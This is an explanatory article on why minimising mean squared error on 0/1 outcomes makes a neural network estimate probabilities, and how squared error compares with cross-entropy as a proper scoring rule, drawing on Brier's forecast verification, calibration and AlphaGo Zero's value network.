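# Why training with mean squared error yields probability estimates, and how it compares with cross-entropy

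## What are the two losses, and what does it mean for a network to output a probability?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into one or more output numbers, using many adjustable numbers called weights. In many applications, the output is meant to be the probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow. Developers don't know the true probabilities, so they collect past cases whose outcomes are known and adjust the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the outcomes. One common loss is mean squared error, the average over the cases of the squared difference between output and outcome. Another is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. Under suitable conditions, training with either loss leads a network to output probabilities, although textbooks usually present only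 cross-entropy for this purpose.

### The binary case

Let x be the input, say this morning's air pressure, temperature and humidity, and let y be the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Among all mornings with the same x, the fraction that turn out rainy is p(x), the probability that y is 1 given x. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, start from this set-up and point out that p(x) never appears in the data. A morning with a 70% chance of rain is recorded as 1 or 0, never as 0.7, so no one can train a network by comparing its output with p(x).

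The probability p(x) also depends on what x contains. A forecaster with a radar image has more information in x than one without, so the two may give different probabilities for the same day without either being wrong. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that every probability depends on a choice of what to measure and how to turn it into a prediction. On his account, even the 1/8 for each face of an eight-sided die comes from attending to the die's symmetry and ignoring everything else. The mathematics of the two losses depends only on the fraction of 1s among cases that share the same x, so it holds whether or not he is right.

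We write q for the network's output on input x. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates, for each weight, how the average loss over a batch of cases would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Although every label is 0 or 1, q will end up near p(x) if the average loss has its minimum there and the steps reach it.

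### From a raw number to an output between 0 and 1

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum, which can be any number from minus infinity to plus infinity. When a further function will turn this number into a probability, it goes by the name of logit; here it is z. For a single yes/no event the usual function is the sigmoid,

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

an S-shaped curve that takes a logit of 0 to 0.5, a logit of 1.386 to 0.8 and a logit of 5 to 0.993. Read backwards, the formula gives z = log(q / (1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386.

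With more than two classes the network produces one logit per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that with three classes

q₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. If the first class is correct, the label is (1, 0, 0).

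A third option is to apply no function at all. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) lists this linear output as the standard choice for predicting continuous quantities. However, q can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The network may well produce 1.1 for a day when rain is nearly certain, or −0.05 for a day when it is nearly impossible.

### The two losses

For one case with output q and outcome y, the losses are

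squared error = (q − y)²

cross-entropy = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)].

The second formula looks more complicated than it is. Since y is 0 or 1, one of its two terms always vanishes, which leaves −log q if the event happened and −log(1 − q) if it did not. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.8 gives these losses:

| Outcome | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens (y = 1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | −log 0.8 ≈ 0.223 |
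| The event does not happen (y = 0) | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | −log 0.2 ≈ 1.609 |

The two columns are on different scales, so 0.223 and 0.04 can't be compared directly. Within each column, the loss is small when the event happens and much larger when it does not. Even a forecaster who gives the true probability of an uncertain event has an average loss above zero under both measures. If the event happens in 80% of such cases, the forecast of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 and an average cross-entropy of about 0.50.

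Both losses extend to more than two classes. Squared error sums the squared differences between the outputs and the one-hot label over all classes, while cross-entropy is still the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. In the three-class example above, with the first class correct, squared error is about 0.18 and cross-entropy is about 0.41.

The losses differ in which outputs they accept. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), cross-entropy works only when the network's output is a probability distribution, whereas squared error works for targets of any kind. For example, if a linear output is 1.1 and the event happens, the squared error is 0.01. If the event does not happen, cross-entropy would require the logarithm of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, which is not a real number.

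### When a number between 0 and 1 is a probability estimate

A sigmoid guarantees only that the output lies between 0 and 1. Even an untrained network with random weights produces numbers in that range. If we square every output of a network that gives excellent probabilities, the results stay between 0 and 1 and rank the cases in the same order, but a day that should get 0.8 now gets 0.64.

People nonetheless tend to read such scores as probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) states that this reading is valid if the model is calibrated, but that the scores of several common classifiers, including modern neural networks, often do not match the observed frequencies.

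Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Gopalan and Hu's example, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) illustrates the typical failure with a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on a set of days, only 70% of which are rainy. A single day can't reveal this failure, because either rain or dry weather is compatible with a calibrated forecast of 90%. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of forecasts.

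Which collection to use is partly a matter of choice. Höltgen considers the usual restriction to groups with equal forecasts unnecessarily narrow. He prefers a looser definition, on which forecasts are calibrated for a given set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. Under this definition, whether forecasts count as calibrated depends heavily on the set. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.9 chance of rain on five days and 0.1 on five others, and it rains only on the five 0.1 days. The forecasts sum to 5 and there are five rainy days, so the forecasts are calibrated on the full set of ten, even though rain fell on the days when it was forecast to be unlikely. Grouping the days by equal forecasts shows that the forecasts are badly calibrated within each group.

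Calibration is useful because it lets people act on a forecast at face value. Gopalan and Hu imagine someone who faces a penalty of 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without one. If that person knows the true probability of rain, the best policy is to take the umbrella whenever it is at least 10%. If they have only a calibrated forecast and no other information, the best policy is the same.

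Calibration is a modest requirement. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A useful estimate of p(x) must also vary with x, and both losses reward this.

### A right decision and a right probability

Many users of a network want a yes or a no, so they compare q with a threshold. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a person chooses this threshold rather than the model learning it in training. Accuracy, the most familiar measure of a classifier, is the share of these yes/no answers that are correct, and it barely reflects the quality of the probabilities.

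Suppose it rains on 70 of 100 days that look alike in the data. One network outputs 0.7 for each day and another outputs 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, both predict rain every day and are right 70 times, so they have the same accuracy. But the first network has a lower mean squared error (0.21 versus 0.29) and a lower average cross-entropy (0.61 versus 1.39). Its output would also be much more useful to someone deciding whether to move a wedding indoors.

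Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, makes the same distinction in medicine. A probabilistic model is judged by how close its predictions come to the true risks, even though a clinician may find it easiest to work with patients sorted into zeros and ones. The clinician can sort patients afterwards and evaluate that step separately. Sorting should come second because the probability can't be recovered from a yes-or-no label.

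### Brier's score for weather forecasts

Meteorologists were using squared error to judge probabilities well before neural networks were in wide use. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written for the US Weather Bureau, discussed a dispute, then more than half a century old, over how to grade forecasters. Under many grading schemes, a forecaster could score better by "playing the system", or announcing something other than what he expected. Brier thought this problem was hard to avoid in general, but saw a way to avoid it when forecasts were stated as probabilities.

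His score squares the difference between the forecast probability of each class of weather and the outcome, which is 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not, then adds up the squares over the classes and averages over the occasions. With two classes, rain and no rain, the error in the second is the same size as the error in the first, with the opposite sign, so the sum is 2(q − y)². Brier's original score therefore runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. The version now standard for binary events counts only one class and runs from 0 to 1.

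Brier worked through ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on today's. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best by announcing 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42 on his scale. Announcing a long-run average of 0.2 would have scored 0.44, so recognising that the period was wetter than usual improved the score slightly. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

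The paper also checks what is now called calibration by comparing forecast probabilities of rain with observed frequencies over a longer series of 85 forecasts. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that a good match between probabilities and frequencies would not be enough to show how useful the forecasts were, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities towards 0 or 1. Some of his colleagues disliked the score at first, which he attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with any confidence.

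### One formula with two reputations

The Brier score equals the mean squared error when the outcome is coded as 0 or 1 and treated as a number to forecast, as Kolassa notes in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. Hoessly traces the mean squared error to Carl Friedrich Gauss and warns that its two uses cause confusion, since statisticians ordinarily use it to compare two continuous values, such as an estimate and the true quantity, rather than a probability with an event.

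Google's glossary gives squared error as the typical loss for regression, which predicts numbers such as house prices. For models that predict probabilities, Google's *Logistic regression* uses cross-entropy instead, explaining that sigmoid outputs need more and more digits to represent as they approach 0 or 1. This computational reason doesn't establish which output would minimize the average squared error.

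Berzal gives a deeper reason for using the two losses on different kinds of outcome. If the outcome equals the model's prediction plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the weights that make the observed data most probable are the ones that minimise squared error. If the outcome is 0 or 1, like the toss of a biased coin, the same reasoning leads to cross-entropy. Rain is an outcome of the second kind. Gaussian noise would not produce only zeros and ones, so on this argument a developer who trains a rain forecaster with squared error has assumed something false about the data.

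Squared error can be justified by assuming Gaussian noise, but it doesn't need that assumption to avoid distorting probabilities. Brier chose the same formula because it encourages honest ones. Berzal's derivation of the best prediction under squared error doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. The best prediction is the mean of the outcomes for a given x, and when the outcomes are zeros and ones, that mean is the fraction of ones.

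## Why does minimising squared error on 0/1 outcomes produce the probability?

The claim that the mean is the best prediction under squared error takes only a few lines of algebra to prove. Consider a single input x. The outcome Y is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the forecaster has to choose one number q before seeing it. The squared error will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives the expected squared error:

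E[(q − Y)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

E[(q − Y)²] = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the variance of Y, which does not depend on the forecast q. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The second term is the excess loss from forecasting q instead of the true probability p. Because it is a square, it is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so only the true probability minimises the expected squared error. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, use the same identity to show that a network can recover the probability from squared error.

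Suppose an input occurs ten times in the data, with seven positive outcomes. The table gives the average loss for several outputs, with absolute error (the distance between q and y) for comparison.

| Output q | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an event happens in 70% of the observed cases, mean squared error is lowest at a prediction of 0.7, the observed frequency. Mean absolute error keeps falling as the prediction rises to 1, so a network trained on it would predict 1 even though the event fails to happen 30% of the time.

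The slopes of the two losses explain the difference. Under squared error, each case pushes q towards its own label with a force proportional to the distance between them. At q = 0.7, seven positives push up in proportion to 0.3 each and three negatives push down in proportion to 0.7 each. These forces balance because 7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7. Under absolute error, every case pushes equally hard at any distance, so the seven positives outweigh the three negatives at every value of q, and q rises to 1.

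A network trained on 0/1 labels may output 0.7 because the classes overlap, so that the same input sometimes belongs to one class and sometimes to the other. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, warned against the rule of thumb that such intermediate outputs mean the network needs more training.

### From one input to a whole function

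A network has to give an output f(x) for every input, not just one. The decomposition holds separately for each x, and averaging it over the inputs gives

E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[p(X)(1 − p(X))] + E[(f(X) − p(X))²].

Again, only the second term depends on the network, and it is zero when f(x) = p(x) for every input that can occur. Training on the labels has the same best solution as training on the true probabilities, which we never observe, because the two average losses differ only by a constant.

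The formula also shows why distinguishing between inputs lowers the network's expected error. If half of all days are humid, with a 70% chance of rain, and the other half are dry, with a 10% chance, a network that outputs the overall rate of 0.4 every day has an expected squared error of 0.24. A network that outputs 0.7 on humid days and 0.1 on dry days has an expected squared error of 0.15.

The same argument works for outcomes of any kind, with the conditional mean E[Y|x], the average outcome among cases with input x, in place of p(x). So a network trained with squared error estimates this mean, which equals P(Y=1|x) when the labels are 0 and 1.

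### Which other losses have this property?

The link between squared error and probabilities was already in Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook on pattern classification, which proved it for a simple one-layer network. Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, extended the proof to networks with several layers and any number of classes, and to a whole family of losses. They considered losses that depend only on the distance u between output and label, f(u), and found that the best output is the probability when

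f′(q) / f′(1 − q) = q / (1 − q),

where f′ is the slope of f. For squared error the slope is 2u, so the ratio on the left is 2q / 2(1 − q), as required. Cross-entropy on 0/1 labels corresponds to f(u) = −log(1 − u), with slope 1/(1 − u), and it also passes.

Most powers of the distance fail the test. If the loss is the distance raised to some power R greater than 1, the best output satisfies

q / (1 − q) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(R − 1)).

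Only R = 2 makes the two odds equal. As R falls towards 1, the exponent grows and the outputs move towards 0 or 1, the values that minimise absolute error. A large R draws every output towards 0.5. For example, with p = 0.7 and R = 4, the output is about 0.57.

These distorted outputs still rank the inputs correctly, as Hampshire and Pearlmutter pointed out, so a developer who needs only the most likely class might not notice the distortion. More data would not remove it, but *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) notes that it may be possible to undo a distortion whose formula is known and invertible. For fourth-power error, this would mean cubing the output's odds. Absolute error cannot be corrected this way because it gives the same output of 1 for probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99.

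Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, found a condition that covers every differentiable loss L(y, q), including ones that do not depend on distance alone. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the best output is always the conditional mean if and only if the slope of the loss has the form

dL/dq = G(q)(q − y),

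where G(q) is positive and does not depend on y. One direction is easy to check. Averaging over the outcomes gives an expected slope of G(q)(q − E[Y]), which is negative below the mean, zero at the mean and positive above it. The other direction holds because, if G differed between two outcomes, some mixture of the two would have its lowest expected loss away from the mean.

| Loss | G, when the slope is written as G × (q − y) | Best output when p = 0.7 |
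|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 0.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 / (q(1 − q)) | 0.7 |
| Absolute error | 1/(1 − q) if y = 1, 1/q if y = 0 | 1 |
| Fourth power | 4(q − y)² | 0.57 |

The last two losses fail because G changes with the outcome. Miller and colleagues give the example of 100 medical records of patients with the same symptom, 90 of whom have the disease. A network trained with either of the first two losses should output 0.9, whereas one trained with the fourth power would output about 0.68.

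Later work removed the restriction to outcomes between 0 and 1. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) proves that, under mild conditions, the losses with this property are exactly the Bregman divergences. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, write these as

L(y, q) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q),

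where φ is a convex (upward-curving) function. Choosing φ(q) = q² gives squared error. Differentiating the formula with respect to q gives φ″(q)(q − y), so Miller and colleagues' G is the curvature of φ. For probability forecasts, these losses are the proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability.

### Does squared error assume Gaussian noise?

Yes/no outcomes don't fit the Gaussian model that is often used to justify squared error. Their variance, p(x)(1 − p(x)), also changes with x, while in the usual Gaussian model it is constant.

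But the derivation above used only the fact that Y is 1 with probability p, not a noise model. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states the general theorem that the conditional mean is the unique minimiser of expected squared error for any outcome whose square has a finite average. Outcomes of 0 and 1 always meet this condition.

Berzal's likelihood argument still favours cross-entropy for 0/1 outcomes. This may matter when data are scarce or the network can't match p(x) exactly, because the two losses weigh errors differently. It doesn't affect where the minimum of the expected loss lies.

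### What changes with other labels?

Some developers code outcomes with labels other than 0 and 1. Hampshire and Pearlmutter showed that if the label is a for a positive outcome and b for a negative one, minimising squared error leads to the mean label, ap + b(1 − p). For example, with labels of 0.9 and 0.1, an event with probability 0.7 gets an output of 0.66. As long as a and b differ, subtracting b from the output and dividing by a − b recovers the probability.

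The most common alternative is −1 and 1. The best output is then 2p − 1, as Panahi and colleagues also derive, so

p = (f + 1) / 2.

An output of 0.4 means a probability of 70%, and an output of 0 means 50%.

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go, coded game results as 1 or −1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a network that takes a board position and produces probabilities for the next move and a single value v. The value passes through tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid but running from −1 to 1. The label z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The loss is made up of (z − v)², a cross-entropy term for the moves and a small penalty on large weights.

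Silver and colleagues describe v as an estimate of the probability of winning. Strictly, that estimate is (v + 1)/2, and it refers to games the program plays against itself, since those supplied the labels. When they report prediction errors, they divide the squared error by 4. Doubling the range of the labels quadruples every squared error, so this division gives the Brier score of (v + 1)/2. After three days of self-play, the network scored 0.177 on a set of games between human professionals. Predicting 50% for every position would have scored 0.25.

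Draws make the value harder to interpret. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which also plays chess, and gave draws a label of 0. The value is then the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A value of 0 could mean a certain draw, or equal chances of winning and losing with no chance of a draw. Minimising squared error still gives the mean label, but with three possible results the mean no longer determines the probability of a win.

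The labels need not be final results. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) trains the value with mean squared error, but each label combines the rewards over the next few moves with the network's own estimate of the position reached after them. The output then approximates the mean of these labels, so reading it as a probability requires a separate argument.

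With more than two classes and one-hot labels, each output has its own 0/1 label for whether the case belongs to that class, so the binary argument applies to each output separately. If class i has true probability pᵢ and the network outputs qᵢ, the total expected squared error is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)². *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) treats this as the mean-squared-error result applied to a vector and identifies the resulting loss with the many-class Brier score. Since the true probabilities add up to 1, the best outputs do too, even if the network doesn't force them to.

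Richard and Lippmann's proof also covers inputs that can have several labels at once, such as a photograph that contains both a dog and a car. Each output then estimates the probability of its own label, and the outputs need not add up to 1.

### Do real networks find the probabilities?

Richard and Lippmann tested the result with simulated data, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. Both problems had a single number as input and equally common classes. In the first, the inputs for each of three classes came from a bell curve with variance 1, and the curves differed only in their centres. In the second, the inputs for each of two classes came equally from two bell curves with variance 2. The centres were −4 and 2 for class 1 and −2 and 4 for class 2. Because the classes alternate along the line, the probability of class 1 falls from about 0.73 at −4 to 0.28 at −2, rises to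 0.72 at 2 and falls again to 0.27 at 4.

They trained three kinds of network with squared error, using 4,000 examples per class. The first was a multilayer perceptron, the standard layered network trained by gradient descent, with 24 units in its hidden (middle) layer. The second was a radial basis function network, whose 24 hidden units each respond to inputs near a particular point. The third built high-order polynomials. All three followed the true probabilities well where examples were plentiful. Where examples were rare, the multilayer perceptron did best. The polynomial network was erratic there, and the radial basis function network's output dropped to zero whatever the true probability was.

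We would expect this pattern from the formula for the whole function. The formula averages (f(X) − p(X))² over inputs, so a large error on inputs that hardly ever occur adds very little to the loss.

Another check, which doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, is whether the outputs sum to 1. The perceptron's outputs summed to nearly 1 for every input, although nothing in the training required it. The other two networks' outputs did so only where data were plentiful.

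Accuracy fell when Richard and Lippmann cut the examples to 3,000 and then 1,000 per class, and also when they cut the hidden units to 12 and then 4. They then trained the perceptron with squared error, cross-entropy and a third loss based on likelihood. The three were about equally accurate, though the likelihood loss was slightly better in one region of the two-class problem. They had to choose the step size of gradient descent carefully, because small changes to it affected accuracy with all three losses.

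These are very easy problems by today's standards, and the paper shows the fit in graphs rather than measuring it. In a similar test with cross-entropy, Panahi and colleagues trained a network with just four hidden units on 20,000 examples from two overlapping classes. The mean squared difference between its outputs and the true probabilities was 0.0000584, a typical error of less than 0.01. Simulations like these show that networks can come close to the theoretical minimum in simple cases, but not how close a large network gets on photographs or medical records, for which nobody knows the true probabilities.

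### What the result assumes

The network must be flexible enough to represent p(x) or closely approximate it. A network that can only produce a straight line can't fit a probability that falls, rises and falls again. Miller and colleagues proved that, in such cases, minimising squared error gives the available function with the smallest average squared distance from p(x). This function may still be far from p(x) for particular inputs.

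There must also be enough data. The derivation minimises the expected loss over all possible cases, while training minimises the average loss over the cases collected. If an input has occurred ten times with seven positives, the best output for those data is 0.7 even if the true probability is 0.6. Most detailed inputs, such as photographs, occur only once, so the observed frequency of positives for each is 0 or 1. A sufficiently flexible network can then reach zero training loss by memorising the labels, without estimating the probabilities.

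The data are therefore informative only if nearby inputs have similar probabilities and the network pools those inputs. Hampshire and Pearlmutter assumed that the inputs fall into a limited number of regions within which the probabilities hardly vary. They gave the example of telling land from sea along a fractal coastline, which breaks this assumption because zooming in always reveals more inlets. They also observed that a less flexible network may do better when data are scarce, because it can learn the broad pattern but not the noise in the sample.

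An earlier Go value network, trained on amateur games, memorised its training data. Its Brier score was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones, which is much worse than always predicting 50%. One likely reason is that all positions in a game share the same final result, so the data contained far fewer independent outcomes than positions. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues avoided the problem by training one network to predict both moves and results, with a low weight on the results. That network scored 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on new ones.

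The data must be representative as well as plentiful. Developers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative cases even when positives are rare, and the network then learns the probabilities that hold in the balanced data. To correct for this, Richard and Lippmann divide each class's output by that class's share of the training data and multiply by its real share. Suppose a network trained on balanced data outputs 0.7 for a disease that affects 10% of patients. The corrected outputs are 0.7 / 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.14 for disease and 0.3 / 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.54 for no disease. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give a probability of disease of about 0.21. The correction works only if the training cases within each class are typical of that class. Oversampling the patients who are hardest to diagnose, for example, would distort the probabilities in a way the correction can't fix.

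Finally, training must reach or come close to the minimum. The proofs establish where the minimum is, but gradient descent may stop early, take steps that are too large, or settle where small changes to the weights no longer help. Richard and Lippmann had trouble with step sizes even on problems with a single input and a few thousand examples.

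## How do squared error and cross-entropy differ as scoring rules?

If a network could match p(x) exactly, squared error and cross-entropy would lead it to the same outputs. Real networks miss p(x) because they are too simple, have too little data or stop training too early. The choice of loss then matters, because the two losses rank these errors differently. Statisticians and meteorologists worked out the difference while looking for fair ways to grade human forecasters.

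### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example of a bad one. Suppose a meteorologist announces a probability q of rain, and a client pays her q if it rains and 1 − q if it does not. If she believes the chance is 70%, she expects to earn 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so she should announce 100%. The payment is 1 minus the absolute error, and it fails for the same reason that absolute error fails as a training loss.

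A rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability p. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to Good in 1952.

The error rate of yes/no answers at a threshold of 0.5 is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. When the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 have the same expected error rate.

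Squared error is strictly proper because its excess loss, (q − p)², is zero only when q = p. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, because the slope of its expected loss, (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it.

With more than two classes, the excess cross-entropy is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). For any t > 0, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = qᵢ/pᵢ shows that Σᵢ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The excess cross-entropy is minus the first sum, so it is never negative.

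### How to build a proper rule from a curve

Let H(p) be the lowest expected loss any forecast can achieve when the true probability is p. For squared error, H(p) = p(1 − p).

With the forecast fixed at 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is 0.04p + 0.64(1 − p), which is a straight line when plotted against p. The line touches the curve H at p = 0.8, where both equal 0.16, and lies above it everywhere else, because only forecasting the true probability achieves the minimum expected loss. The line is therefore the tangent to H at 0.8. Every other forecast also gives a tangent, and a curve that lies below all its tangents must bend downwards.

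The construction also works in reverse. Draw any smooth curve H that bends downwards between 0 and 1. For a forecast q, draw the tangent at q and read off its height at the two ends. The height at p = 1 is the loss if the event happens, and the height at p = 0 is the loss if it does not:

L(1, q) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)

L(0, q) = H(q) − qH′(q)

The resulting rule is proper because the tangent never falls below the curve, and strictly proper if the curve has no straight segments. With H(q) = q(1 − q), whose slope is 1 − 2q, the formulas give (1 − q)² and q², which are the squared-error losses. With the entropy H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), they give −log q and −log(1 − q), which are the cross-entropy losses.

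According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery later extended the characterisation to general sets. Savage's 1971 version is cited most often. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards rather than losses, which reverses the sign, so in their theorem every proper rule comes from a convex function, −H, which is the φ in the formula for Bregman divergences.

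The excess loss is the vertical gap, at the true probability p, between the tangent drawn at q and the curve:

excess loss = H(q) + H′(q)(p − q) − H(p).

| Loss | Lowest expected loss H(p) | Excess loss of forecast q |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | p(1 − p) | (q − p)² |
| Cross-entropy | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) | p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) |

The last entry is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a forecaster predicts 0.8 for an event with a true probability of 0.5, the excess squared error is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 and the excess cross-entropy is 0.916 − 0.693 = 0.223.

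The excess squared error stays the same if the true and announced probabilities are swapped. Savage proved that no other proper rule for yes/no events has this symmetry, apart from rescaled versions of squared error. Under cross-entropy, the excess loss is 0.041 for announcing 1% when the true chance is 5%, but 0.025 for announcing 5% when the true chance is 1%. The excess squared error is 0.0016 in both cases.

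### The decisions behind each loss

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain the difference in terms of the decisions people make with forecasts. The penalties for the two possible mistakes can be scaled to add up to 1, so that a false alarm has penalty c and a missed event has penalty 1 − c. The best policy is then to act when the probability of the event exceeds c. In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, the penalties were 0.1 and 0.9, so the threshold was 0.1. People who weigh the two mistakes differently have different thresholds.

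Suppose many people with different thresholds all rely on the same forecast q. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below q has acted for nothing and pays c. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above q has failed to act and pays 1 − c. Let w(c) be the weight given to people with threshold c. The total cost is then

L(0, q) = ∫ c w(c) dc, from 0 to q

L(1, q) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from q to 1.

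These integrals are q² and (1 − q)², the two values of squared error, when the weight is a constant 2. They are −log(1 − q) and −log q, the two values of cross-entropy, when w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). Buja and colleagues build on earlier theorems by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, by Savage and by Schervish, which show that essentially every proper rule is a mixture of this kind. The weight w equals both Miller and colleagues' G and the curvature of −H.

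| Threshold c | A missed event costs as much as | Weight under squared error | Weight under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 false alarm | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 false alarms | 2 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 99 false alarms | 2 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 999 false alarms | 2 | 1,001 |

Squared error gives every threshold the same weight. Cross-entropy gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5, and its weights are symmetric around 0.5.

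An inaccurate forecast leads a person to the wrong decision only if their threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability. The excess loss is the total expected harm from these wrong decisions. For small errors it is roughly w(p)(q − p)²/2, so cross-entropy penalizes the same error more when p is near 0 or 1. Forecasting 0.51 when the true probability is 0.50 adds about 0.0002 to the expected cross-entropy, while forecasting 0.03 when it is 0.02 adds about 0.0019. The excess squared error is 0.0001 in both cases.

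The weights matter most when a model is too simple to get all the probabilities right. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset devised by Hand and Vinciotti, in which the probability rises like a spiral staircase over a square. For any threshold, a straight line separates the cases with probabilities above the threshold from those below, but the lines for different thresholds are not parallel. They fitted 4,000 simulated cases with a model whose lines for different thresholds are always parallel. With cross-entropy, the model's line for a threshold of 0.3 ran in the wrong direction, nearly parallel to the true line for 0.5. With a proper rule whose weights peak near 0.3, the line was close to correct.

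Buja and colleagues also tried the idea on 724 records from a diabetes dataset, using 400 random splits into training and test cases. A rule that gave more weight to high probabilities led to significantly better decisions than cross-entropy at a threshold of 0.95. The improvement was borderline at 0.9, and the decisions were slightly worse at 0.5. They expect less benefit for flexible models, which don't have to sacrifice accuracy in one range to gain it in another.

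### A rare event on which the two disagree

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.01. One forecaster announces 0.0001 and another announces 0.05.

| Forecast | Distance from the truth | Ratio to the truth | Excess squared error | Excess cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 100 times too low | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 times too high | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

If an event's true probability is 0.01, a forecast of 0.0001 scores much better than a forecast of 0.05 under squared error, but worse under cross-entropy. Squared error depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true probability, and 0.0001 is closer to 0.01 than 0.05 is. For rare events, cross-entropy depends mainly on the ratio between them, and 0.0001 is too low by a factor of 100, while 0.05 is too high by a factor of only 5.

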